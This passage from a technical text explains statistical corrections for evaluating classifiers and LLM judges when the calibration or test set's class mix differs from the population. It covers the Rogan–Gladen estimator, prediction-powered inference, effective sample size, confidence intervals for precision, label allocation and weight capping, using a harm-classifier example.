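θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is *Youden's J*, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and a model's true accuracy is 0.50, the judge accepts 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.55 of the answers. The estimator then returns (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.50.

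Suppose now that 70% of the answers in the calibration set are correct. Sensitivity and specificity each involve only one class, so under label-only selection both still converge to their population values. The estimate of θ therefore converges to the true accuracy. It is slightly biased in small samples because it divides by an estimated J.

### Why prediction-powered inference fails here

*Prediction-powered inference* is a popular alternative that corrects the judge's average and never estimates its sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average a model's predictions over many unlabelled cases, then subtract the average gap between prediction and truth on a labelled sample:

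estimate = (judge's share in the population) − (judge's share − human share in the calibration set)

The method works well when the labelled sample is random. In one application, showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it.

The correction fails with the 70% calibration set. The judge accepts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 of that set, and humans accept 0.70. The judge's acceptance rate therefore appears to be 0.01 too low, and the corrected figure is 0.55 + 0.01 = 0.56. In the population the judge's rate is 0.05 too high, so the correction moves the estimate further from the true value of 0.50. This happens because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers partly cancel in the average gap, to a degree that depends on the share of answers that humans accept.

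The error has a simple form. The method converges to a weighted average of two accuracies:

J · (accuracy in the population) + (1 − J) · (accuracy in the calibration set) = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.56

With 200 calibration labels and unlimited judge verdicts, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.51 to 0.61 and exclude the true value. More labels would only narrow the interval around 0.56. The error is worse for a rare class. The method applied to the harm classifier and its balanced test set estimates the harmful share at 8.7% instead of 2%, even though J is 0.86.

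A refinement called PPI++ is more vulnerable still. It can be written as

estimate = human share in the calibration set + λ · (judge's share in the population − judge's share in the calibration set)

and it sets λ to minimise variance. Plain prediction-powered inference has λ = 1. In the example, the variance-minimising λ is about 0.69 when computed from the calibration set, and the estimate becomes 0.60. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes-or-no labels this is equivalent, in large samples, to using the judge's predictive values, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of rejected answers that are correct. Both shares depend on the class mix, just as precision does.

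Lee and colleagues list what the calibration set and the population must have in common for each method to work. The table adds the estimates for this example.

| Method | Estimate (truth 0.50) | What has to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's verdicts alone | 0.55 | Nothing, but the judge's errors have to cancel |
| Human labels in the calibration set alone | 0.70 | Share of correct answers |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.56 | Average gap between judge and human |
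| Predictive values, or PPI++ | 0.60 | Share correct among accepted and among rejected answers |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50 | Sensitivity and specificity |

### Reweighting leads back to Rogan–Gladen

Class weights should repair prediction-powered inference, since the calibration set differs from the population only in its class shares. The trouble is that the weights require the population share of correct answers, which is the number the evaluator is after. So call it t and carry on. Correct answers get the weight t/0.7 and incorrect ones (1 − t)/0.3. In the reweighted set, humans accept a share t and the judge accepts 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.7t. The corrected estimate is

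0.55 − (0.2 + 0.7t − t) = 0.35 + 0.3t

Weights computed from t are right only if the estimate they produce also equals t. Setting 0.35 + 0.3t = t gives t = 0.35/0.7 = 0.50, which is the Rogan–Gladen calculation. An evaluator who starts from t = 0.70 and repeats the correction gets 0.56, 0.518 and 0.505, converging to the same value.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reaches the same result through λ. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets but the sets differ in accuracy, the PPI++ formula is unbiased only when λ = 1/J, where it reduces algebraically to Rogan–Gladen. In the example, 1/J is 1.43, about twice the value that minimises variance, so the λ that makes the estimate robust to the class mix does not give the lowest variance. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version of their method for label shift that relies on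 a confusion matrix estimated within classes.

### Tests with shifted calibration sets

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They held the true accuracy on 1,000 test answers at 0.5 and varied the share of correct answers in a calibration set of 200 from 0.25 to 0.75, averaging over 10,000 runs. The Rogan–Gladen estimator was unbiased at every share. Every other method that uses the calibration set was biased whenever the share differed from 0.5. By the weighted-average formula, the error of prediction-powered inference would reach 0.10 in either direction as the share moved to 0.25 or 0.75.

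In another of their simulations, the calibration set was always half correct and half incorrect, while the true accuracy varied from 0 to 1. Their 95% intervals, which include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy. Intervals based on the judge's verdicts alone almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors cancel.

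Both simulations give the judge fixed error rates, which is what the estimator assumes. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) provide a more independent test in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using real human preferences and a rival method of their own. Their method fits a curve that converts the judge's continuous score into an expected human label, then averages the converted scores. They used 9,999 pairs of chatbot responses for which people had chosen the better one, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The first response won about 51% of the time in the test set, and they varied that share in the calibration set.

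| | Continuous calibration | Rogan–Gladen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias, calibration share 0.30 | −0.14 | Near zero |
| Bias, calibration share 0.70 | +0.14 | Near zero |
| Average size of the bias over all shares | Grows in proportion to the mismatch | Below 0.007 |
| Typical error (root mean square) with no mismatch | 0.009 | 0.032 |

About 70% of the mismatch in class shares carried over into the continuous estimate as bias. Landesberg and Narayan prefer their own method when the shares match, but concede that Rogan–Gladen has a real advantage here when the evaluator can't control the calibration set. Their figures suggest that the preference should switch at a mismatch of roughly four or five percentage points, which produces a bias of 0.03 and cancels the continuous method's lead. Few evaluators who inherit a calibration set could rule out a mismatch that small.

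Expectation-maximisation, covered in the previous section, is a third option that also uses continuous scores and allows the class shares to differ, provided that the scores are calibrated.

### The cost in precision

When the calibration set is a random sample, Rogan–Gladen is the wrong choice on efficiency grounds. Chen and colleagues prove that its large-sample variance exceeds that of plain prediction-powered inference for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. For the judge in the example, with 200 calibration labels (half of them correct, as in the population) and unlimited verdicts, the standard errors are:

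| Method | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| Human labels alone, no judge | 0.035 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.036 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.027 |
| PPI++ | 0.025 |

So a fairly good judge, corrected with Rogan–Gladen, adds nothing to what 200 random human labels already provide. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge helps only when both exceed about 0.854, and even then only for accuracies in a range around one half. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' responses, met the condition for the comparison they examined. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

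Choi and colleagues found similar results with newer models. They had each of eight models judge the other seven on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would need fewer human labels than grading a random sample, and on a benchmark that includes images, none would. High agreement with the answer key didn't guarantee a reduction. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as grading without it. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge can agree with the key on most answers by accepting nearly all of them.

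These comparisons are less discouraging for somebody who already has a calibration set sampled by label. Those labels can't be used on their own to estimate accuracy (they would give 0.70 in the example), so the human-only alternative requires paying for new ones.

A weak judge greatly increases the variance, because the estimator divides every error by J. If the measured specificity is off by 0.02, the estimate for a model with 50% accuracy moves by about 0.014 when J is 0.7 and about 0.05 when J is 0.2. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also tested real judges on Chatbot Arena votes, with fewer than 50 calibration labels per comparison. The 90% intervals for Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, for a quantity between 0 and 1. Those for PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide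 and contained the true value about as often as they should.

Correction can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate, using 10% of the votes for calibration. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the order was exactly right in 86% of random splits without correction and in only 46% with it. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, correction raised that share from 0% to 37%.

Two other papers propose methods for when labels are few. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate by maximum likelihood while constraining the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which lowers the variance but adds a small bias. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) is meant for pass-or-fail decisions and converts the failure threshold into a rejection rate for the judge instead of correcting the estimate. If a model may get at most 10% of answers wrong, the judge in the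 example should reject at most 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 17% of them. This avoids dividing by J, but a weak judge still makes the decision hard. With a J of 0.1, the rejection rates for a model that gets 10% wrong and one that gets nothing wrong would differ by only one percentage point.

### Sharing one calibration set across models

Rogan–Gladen corrects for a different proportion of correct answers in the calibration set, but not for different kinds of answers within each class. Suppose the incorrect answers in the calibration set are unusually easy to spot, so the judge rejects 90% of them instead of 80%. The estimate becomes (0.55 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.56, which is as wrong as the estimate from prediction-powered inference.

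The same problem arises when evaluators calibrate a judge on one model's answers and reuse the judge's error rates for another model. This saves a lot of labelling, but selection then depends on a feature (which model wrote the answer). Fiedler tested this reuse on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge and the benchmark's answer key in place of human labels.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
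| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Share accepted by the judge | 0.699 | 0.826 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen's answers | 0.244 | 0.577 |

Gemma is better than Qwen by 0.048, but the estimate from the shared calibration is that Gemma is worse by 0.330, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.493 to −0.194. The judge rejects a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Because the estimator uses the judge's rates for Qwen, it treats those rejections as evidence that Gemma is often wrong.

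Sharing a calibration set can never fix a ranking that the judge gets wrong. The specificity terms cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

difference in accuracy = (difference in shares accepted)/J

If J is positive, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw one and is larger in magnitude. Here the raw difference was −0.127, and dividing it by a J of about 0.38 gave −0.33.

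Calibrating on each model's own answers removed the false confidence but left an interval from −0.635 to 0.528. PPI++ with labels for each model estimated the gap at 0.149, which was in the right direction but too large. However, its labelled answers were a random sample, so this result doesn't apply to calibration sets sampled by label.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two, a check that label-only selection doesn't distort. The check gave a clear warning in biology. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 0.089 behind when the two models were practically tied. When two models are close, an interval that includes zero is therefore weak evidence that a shared calibration will compare them correctly.

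Landesberg and Narayan also check each system by having a trusted grader label about 50 to 200 of its responses and testing whether the calibrated scores are right on average. In their main experiment, with GPT-5 as the trusted grader, three systems passed. A fourth, instructed to be unhelpful, failed because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The responses for this check have to be a random sample of the system's output. If the evaluator oversamples some labels, the average error changes with the mix of labels, and a sound calibration can fail the test.

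## How unequal weights affect variance, and how to allocate labels

Class weights correct the mix of cases in a test set without adding any cases. In the running example, each harmless test conversation represents 196 in the month's traffic, so a chance error in the harmless half of the sample is magnified 49 times as much as one in the harmful half. This greatly increases the variance of some metrics and doesn't affect others. An evaluator who knows which metrics are affected can allocate the same number of labels to get much more precise estimates.

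### The variance of a class-weighted mean

A class-weighted average, such as accuracy, combines the average within each class according to the population shares. If the evaluator draws n(y) cases at random from class y, that class's average has a variance of σ²(y)/n(y), where σ²(y) is the variance of the measured quantity within the class. The draws from different classes are independent, so the variances add up:

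variance = Σ Q(y)² · σ²(y)/n(y)

For accuracy, σ² is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 among harmful conversations and 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 among harmless ones. The variance is therefore

0.02² × 0.09/500 + 0.98² × 0.0384/500 = 0.00000007 + 0.0000738

which gives a standard error of 0.0086. Almost all of it comes from the harmless class. A plain random sample of 1,000 conversations would give 0.0063, so for accuracy the balanced test set is only as good as about 535 random conversations. (The formula slightly overstates the error, because the evaluator drew a quarter of all the harmful conversations without replacement. The calculations below ignore this.)

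The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a shortcut in 1965 that needs only the weights. If σ² is the same in every class, the variance equals σ²/n_eff, where n_eff is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ² = 1,000²/(500 × 0.04² + 500 × 1.96²) = 520

That is close to the exact 535 for accuracy.

### What the effective sample size leaves out

Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 520 for every metric computed on this test set, but the effective size should depend on what is being averaged. It does under the definition used in importance sampling, which compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of a plain average over random draws from the target population. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) start from this definition and show that the usual formula follows only after several approximations that drop the dependence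 on the metric. The formula's result also can never exceed the actual number of cases.

The test set has 500 harmful conversations. A random sample would need 25,000 conversations to include that many, so the true effective size for recall is 25,000.

For precision, using 520 as the sample size errs in the other direction. It gives a standard error of √(0.315 × 0.685/520) = 0.020 and a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.35. The correct interval, derived below, runs from about 0.23 to 0.41. Precision depends only on flagged conversations, and the 20 false positives among them carry 69% of the weight.

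Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the absolute value of the quantity being averaged before applying the formula. If that quantity is an indicator for flagged conversations, the effective size is 42. This is too pessimistic for precision but, unlike 520, it is a useful warning.

The effective sample size can also mislead when the weights are equal. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which the sampling distribution matches the target exactly, so the formula returns the full sample size, yet the relative error in estimating a rare event's probability grows without limit as the event gets rarer. Similarly, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has an effective size of 1,000 but only about 20 harmful cases for measuring recall. A test set of 990 harmful conversations and 10 harmless ones measures recall very well, even though its effective size is about 10.

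### Confidence intervals for precision

Precision is easiest to handle on the scale of log-odds, where the class share is just an added constant:

log-odds of precision = log[Q/(1 − Q)] + log(recall) − log(false positive rate)

The *delta method* approximates the variance of a function from its slope. For the logarithm of a proportion p measured on n cases it gives (1 − p)/(np). With n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless test cases, and a known Q,

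variance = (1 − recall)/(recall · n₁) + (1 − FPR)/(FPR · n₀) = 0.1/450 + 0.96/20 = 0.048

where FPR is the false positive rate. The standard error is 0.22. The log-odds of precision are −0.78, so the 95% interval runs from −1.21 to −0.35, which converts back to 0.23 and 0.41. The 20 false positives account for more than 99% of the variance.

It is a mistake to treat the 5,720 flags in the weighted confusion matrix as 5,720 observations, which would give an interval from 0.30 to 0.33. In *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities*, van Zaane, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012) warn against this and compare six other methods. From records of patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, they repeatedly drew a cohort of 1,400, kept everyone who had a clot (the cases) and added one to four times as many people who didn't (the controls). They preferred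 the bootstrap, which had good coverage in most settings and gave only slightly wider intervals than the delta method. The delta-method intervals contained the true precision too rarely, especially when controls far outnumbered cases.

That result is probably due more to the class share than to the delta method. The formula treats Q as exact, but in the simulation the share of patients with a clot varied from cohort to cohort, while the true precision was that of the population the cohorts were drawn from. For one of the two tests, with a 10% share and equal numbers of cases and controls, this variation adds about twice as much variance as the errors in estimating recall and the false positive rate combined. An evaluator who wants the precision for one month, and knows that month's share, doesn't have this problem.

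To bootstrap the running example, the evaluator samples with replacement within each class, drawing 500 harmful and 500 harmless test conversations, recomputes the weighted precision, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results run from about 0.24 to 0.43. Resampling within classes keeps the class sizes fixed, as they were in the original design.

Both methods fail when there are no false positives. The delta method divides by zero, and every bootstrap sample has a precision of 1, so the interval has no width. If a strict threshold catches half of the harmful conversations and flags none of the 500 harmless ones, an exact binomial interval for the false positive rate extends to 0.7%, so precision could be as low as 0.58.

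### Intervals when the weights are estimates

If the class share Q is estimated from a separate random sample of m labelled cases, its error adds 1/(m · Q(1 − Q)) to the variance of the log-odds. *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* gives delta-method intervals for this situation. With m = 1,000 and a share of 2%, the extra term is 0.051, which more than doubles the variance and widens the interval for precision to between 0.20 and 0.46.

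Adding a term doesn't work if the evaluator estimated the share from the classifier's own flags, because the errors in the share and the false positive rate are then correlated. The bootstrap can account for this if each round resamples both the labelled and the unlabelled conversations, re-estimates the weights, and then computes precision. With few labels, the finite-sample regions for estimated weights described earlier are safer.

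### Splitting a fixed number of labels between the classes

The variance formula also shows how to divide the labels. For a fixed total, the variance of the log-odds of precision is smallest when

n₁/n₀ = √{[(1 − recall)/recall] / [(1 − FPR)/FPR]} = √(0.111/24) = 0.068

With 1,000 labels, that means about 64 harmful conversations and 936 harmless ones. The formula doesn't include Q, so if the evaluator knows Q, the best split doesn't depend on how rare harm is.

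| Harmful | Harmless | Standard error, log-odds of precision | 95% interval for precision | Standard error, recall | Kish's effective size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 980 | 0.173 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.067 | 1,000 |
| 64 | 936 | 0.165 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.038 | 969 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.175 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.021 | 832 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.220 | 0.23 to 0.41 | 0.013 | 520 |
| 936 | 64 | 0.612 | 0.12 to 0.60 | 0.010 | 67 |

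The best split for precision makes the standard error of recall almost three times as large as an even split does. But the standard error of precision barely changes between 20 and 200 harmful conversations, so 200 harmful conversations and 800 others looks like the best compromise here. That split raises the standard error of precision about 6% above its minimum and keeps the standard error of recall at 0.021.

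The top row shows what a random sample would contain on average. It does well on precision only because the evaluator adjusts it to match the known class share. Without that adjustment, chance variation in the number of harmful conversations would raise the standard error from 0.17 to 0.28.

The best split depends on the metric. The estimate of accuracy has the lowest variance with about 30 harmful conversations, which is close to a random sample. For the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful, the best split is 936 harmful and 64 harmless, the reverse of the split for precision, because both terms under the square root become their reciprocals. *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy* derives the best ratio for the ROC curve. According to the paper, researchers commonly sample equal numbers of cases and controls, which can be optimal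 for testing whether a marker is associated with a disease, but classification raises quite different considerations.

Choosing the split requires a rough idea of the error rates, for instance from a small pilot. If the false positive rate were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the best number of harmful conversations would be 32 instead of 64. A rough guess is usually enough because the variance changes little near the best split. Steinberg's *Sample Size for Positive and Negative Predictive Value in Diagnostic Research* describes methods for finding both the split and the total when a study has to prove that precision meets a target. The methods use large-sample formulas, so Steinberg recommends checking them by simulation for smaller studies. In the running example, an interval of about five percentage points either side takes roughly 2,000 labels at the best split and 3,400 at an even one.

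### Adaptive sampling when positives are very rare

All of this assumes that the evaluator can draw from each class at will. When nobody has labelled the traffic yet, the evaluator has to find the harmful conversations first. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that with N randomly chosen labels the variance of recall is

recall · (1 − recall)/(N · Q)

so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/Q. Accuracy has no such factor. In some applications, such as matching records between large databases, there may be one positive among a million cases.

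The method labels cases in batches. It first estimates each case's probability of being positive from the classifier's scores, and uses these estimates to decide which cases are worth labelling. After each batch, it updates the estimates and the sampling probabilities. Each label gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p is the case's probability under random sampling and q is the probability the method used. The evaluator always knows q because it depends on features and past labels, not on the case's unseen label. Pinterest's sampling by risk score works on the same principle, but its sampling rule is fixed rather than updated after each batch.

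Marchant and Rubinstein also derive the q that gives the lowest variance for a chosen metric. Working it out for the metrics in this example gives:

- for precision, q is zero for unflagged cases and proportional to p(x) · √E[(Y − precision)² | x] for flagged ones;
- for recall, q is proportional to p(x) · √P(Y = 1 | x), times (1 − recall) for flagged cases and times recall for unflagged ones.

At a recall of 0.90, an unflagged conversation should therefore be nine times as likely to get a label as a flagged one with the same probability of harm. Missed cases are rare among the positives, and each one found changes the estimate a lot.

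A sample tuned to precision can't be used to estimate recall, because it contains no unflagged cases. If the labels may be reused, the paper suggests mixing some purely random sampling into q. It proves that the estimates converge to the true value as long as q is above zero for every case that could affect the metric and the weights don't vary too much. It also derives approximate confidence regions.

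The tests covered seven datasets with known labels, ranging from about one negative per positive to 3,381. After 2,000 labels, the method had the lowest error in estimating F1, or tied for the lowest, on six of the seven. One dataset has 53,753 pairs of product records, of which only about 50 are true matches, so 2,000 random labels would include about two. On this dataset, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favour informative cases. Random sampling was competitive on the datasets with milder imbalance. A simpler version of the method that fixes q in advance did about as well as the adaptive one when the classifier's scores were good estimates to begin with.

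### When a few cases carry most of the weight

Class weights take only two values in the running example. Weights that depend on features can vary far more, and a handful of cases may then determine the result. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions the required number of cases is about

exp(D), where D is the average of log(weight) over the target population

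with weights scaled to average 1 in the sample. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For the balanced test set it is 0.60, so exp(D) is only 1.8, and sample size is no obstacle to estimating an ordinary average.

Estimating the probability of a rare event to within a small relative error takes more cases. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate result for this, which uses the divergence from the sampling distribution to the target distribution restricted to the rare event. False positives all have the same weight, so for them the threshold is one divided by their share of the test set. This is 1/0.02 = 50 cases with an even split and 2,500 with 990 harmful and 10 harmless, so 1,000 cases would be too few with the uneven split. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) later found the exact condition for the relative error to vanish, in *Consistency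 considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. With class weights, the condition is that the expected number of false positives in the test set grows without limit.

The threshold can rise very fast with the number of features. Suppose each case has 100 independent yes-or-no features, and that "yes" has a probability of 0.5 in the test set and 0.7 in the population. The paper includes an equivalent example, and its formula puts the threshold at exp(D) ≈ 3,700 cases, with a wide margin on either side. A calculation based on the variance would give about 2.8 million cases, far more than necessary. Ten times as many features would raise D tenfold, making the required sample too large to be feasible.

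The standard error computed from such a sample can be misleadingly small. If the sample doesn't yet include the few cases with enormous weights, the estimated variance will be small too. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that if you stop sampling once the estimated variance is small, you will, with high probability, stop by a sample size that doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. They propose checking the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and give 1% as a possible cutoff. The balanced test set passes at 0.2%, and the one with 10 harmless conversations fails at 9.8%. Among flagged conversations alone, the largest share is 3.4% at the current threshold and 16% at the strict threshold, where there is a single false positive. Chatterjee and Diaconis show with a counterexample that this check can't detect heavily weighted cases that are missing from the sample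 altogether.

An unbiased estimator can give absurd estimates, as in a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu, retold in *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026). A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, an average one, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. If the draw picks Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is barely more than Sambo's weight. If it picks Jumbo, the largest, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The Hájek estimator would give 50 times the weight of whichever elephant was drawn.

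### Evidence from crop maps

*Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, measured how concentrated weights affect the evaluation of crop maps. Field teams label parcels that are easy to reach, so a map's test labels over-represent them. Selection depends on features of the parcel and not on the crop. The study used five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations give the crop on every declared parcel, so the true performance is known. It simulated six collection practices, such as labelling near roads or skipping small parcels, with 1,000 labels per run, and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

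Ordinary cross-validation on the biased labels overstated macro-F1 by up to 0.20. To correct this, the team used weighted prediction-powered inference. They tried weights from the true sampling probabilities and weights estimated by a model trained to distinguish labelled parcels from a random sample of the region. That model used satellite embeddings (numerical summaries of satellite images), the variable that biased the label collection, or both.

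| Weights | Average size of the bias | Typical error in a single run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (cross-validation) | 0.053 | 0.057 |
| True sampling probabilities | 0.009 | 0.043 |
| Estimated from the collection variable | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| Estimated from embeddings | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| Estimated from both | 0.014 | 0.044 |

The true weights had the least bias, but the embedding weights had a slightly smaller error in a typical run. Under the most damaging practice in each region, the effective sample size was between 48 and 95 with embeddings, between 10 and 34 with the collection variable, and as low as 12 with the true weights. The embeddings separated labelled parcels from the rest less well, so they spread the weight over more labels. An error of 0.040 is only slightly below 0.043 but well below 0.061, even though the weights that gave 0.040 and 0.061 have the same average bias. An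 evaluator gets only one run, so the last column matters more than the one before it.

Weighting can increase the error when the original bias is small. In the German region of Osnabrück, under the most damaging practice there, weighting removed the average bias of 0.026 but raised the typical error from 0.027 to 0.037. As Zaytar and colleagues point out, a large effective sample size doesn't show that the correction is good, since unweighted cross-validation has the full 1,000 and corrects nothing.

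The 95% delta-method intervals, which treat the embedding weights as fixed, were too narrow. They contained the true value in 89% of runs overall and 85% under the most damaging practices. Under those same practices, intervals from a bootstrap that re-estimated the weights in every round contained it in only 80% of runs. With the true weights, the delta method's coverage was 90% overall and 94% under the most damaging practices, so estimating the weights explains only part of the shortfall.

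The team also applied the method to Kenyan labels collected with helmet-mounted cameras along roads, where the true performance is unknown. The estimate of macro-F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.61, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. The 2,478 labels had an effective sample size of only 20, and 8 labels carried half of the total weight. The estimate fell in all 30 repetitions, so the direction of the change is believable, but the value of 0.61 is very uncertain.

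### Capping large weights

Capping large weights, a common practice, makes no sense when the weights depend only on the label. Suppose the evaluator in the running example caps the weight of 196 for harmless conversations at 50. The weights of the harmful test cases still add up to 2,000, but those of the harmless ones now add up to 25,000, as if harmful conversations made up 7.4% of the traffic. The estimated precision becomes 1,800/(1,800 + 1,000) = 0.64, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.73 that excludes the true value of 0.315.

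The cap doesn't reduce the noise. Precision still depends on the same 20 false positives, and the standard error of its log-odds is still 0.22, because the cap changes only the constant. But Kish's effective sample size rises from 520 to 580, which makes the result look more reliable.

Capping can help when weights vary within a class. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 harmful conversations are in English, and the evaluator sampled 450 of them. The other 200 are in other languages, and the evaluator could sample only 4 of those. The weights are then 4 for the English conversations and 50 for the others. If the classifier catches 92% of the harmful conversations in English and 72% of the others, its true recall is 0.90.

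| Largest weight allowed | Bias in recall | Standard error | Typical error (root mean square) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (no cap) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 20 | +0.011 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| 4 (equal weights) | +0.018 | 0.013 | 0.022 |

A cap of 20 gives the lowest total error because it makes the estimate much less dependent on four conversations. But it does so only if the classifier does almost as well on the rare group as on the common one. If the classifier caught only 20% of the harmful conversations in other languages and 98% of those in English, overall recall would still be 0.90, but the cap of 20 would create a bias of 0.045, about twice the standard error without a cap. The evaluator can't tell from four conversations which situation applies.

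*Pareto smoothing* is a gentler alternative that replaces the largest weights with values from a smooth curve fitted to them. The curve's shape parameter indicates how heavy the tail is, and the variance of the weights becomes infinite once it exceeds 0.5. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) reports that beyond this point the effective sample size is highly unreliable for raw weights, but after smoothing it remains useful up to about 0.7.

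*Trimming* drops the cases with extreme selection probabilities. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, tested trimming in simulations that estimated a medical treatment's effect, where the weights are inverse probabilities of receiving the treatment. With 500 patients, 40% of them treated, and many probabilities close to 0 or 1, trimming at 0.05 cut the typical error from 1.04 to 0.20, for a true effect of 1. When the model for the probabilities was wrong, trimming cut the error only from 1.22 to 0.81, and nearly all of the remaining error was bias.

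The simulation favours trimming in one respect: the treatment had the same effect on every patient, so dropping some of them couldn't change the effect being estimated. A classifier's error rate usually varies across the test set. In the crop maps, the classifier often got wrong the parcels that field teams tended to skip, and trimming would have removed the labels that revealed these errors.

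## When selection depends on more than the label

Class weights assume that every case in a class had the same chance of entering the test set. A test set that over-represents easily recognised cases breaks this assumption, and an archive of user reports probably over-represents them. Suppose half of the 2,000 harmful conversations in the running example are blatant and half are subtle, but the archive contains four times as many blatant ones as subtle ones.

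| | Blatant | Subtle | All harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the target population | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Selection probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 on average |
| In the test set | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Flagged, in the test set | 390 | 60 | 450 |
| Recall | 0.975 | 0.60 | 0.90 in the test set, 0.79 in the population |

The classifier still flags 450 of the 500 harmful conversations in the test set, a recall of 0.90. But in the month's traffic it catches 975 + 600 = 1,575 of 2,000 harmful conversations, so its true recall is 0.79. It misses 425, more than twice the 200 we would estimate from the test set. Class weights can't change the estimate of 0.90, because they cancel in recall.

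Precision is off by less. The true value is 1,575/(1,575 + 3,920) = 0.287, and the class-weighted estimate is 0.315.

Counting the classifier's flags in all the traffic doesn't reveal the problem either. The weighted confusion matrix predicts 5,720 flags, and the classifier raises 5,495. The difference of 225 is well within the prediction's error, because uncertainty about the false positive rate alone contributes a standard error of about 860.

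### Two populations behind one test set

A larger test set would make the flag count a more precise check, but it wouldn't determine recall. The next table shows two populations with different recall that produce the same data.

| | Population A | Selection probability in A | Population B | Selection probability in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, flagged | 1,800 | 1/4 | 1,575 | 2/7 |
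| Harmful, not flagged | 200 | 1/4 | 425 | 2/17 |
| Harmless, flagged | 3,920 | 1/196 | 4,145 | about 1/207 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 94,080 | 1/196 | 93,855 | about 1/196 |

In both populations, multiplying each count by its selection probability gives the test set counts of 450, 50, 20 and 480. Both also have 2,000 harmful conversations and 5,720 flags. An evaluator with the class shares, the labelled test set and the classifier's output on all the traffic could therefore not tell A from B. Yet recall is 0.90 in A and 0.79 in B, and precision is 0.315 in A and 0.275 in B.

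Recording more features doesn't help the evaluator choose between A and B. That requires a fact or an assumption from outside the data. For any combination of features, the evaluator can count the unlabelled conversations that have it, but can't tell from the data how many of those are harmful. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) makes the same argument about customer ratings. Any set of response probabilities is compatible with the observed ratings, as long as the population shares it implies add up to one.

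### A satellite detector in the field

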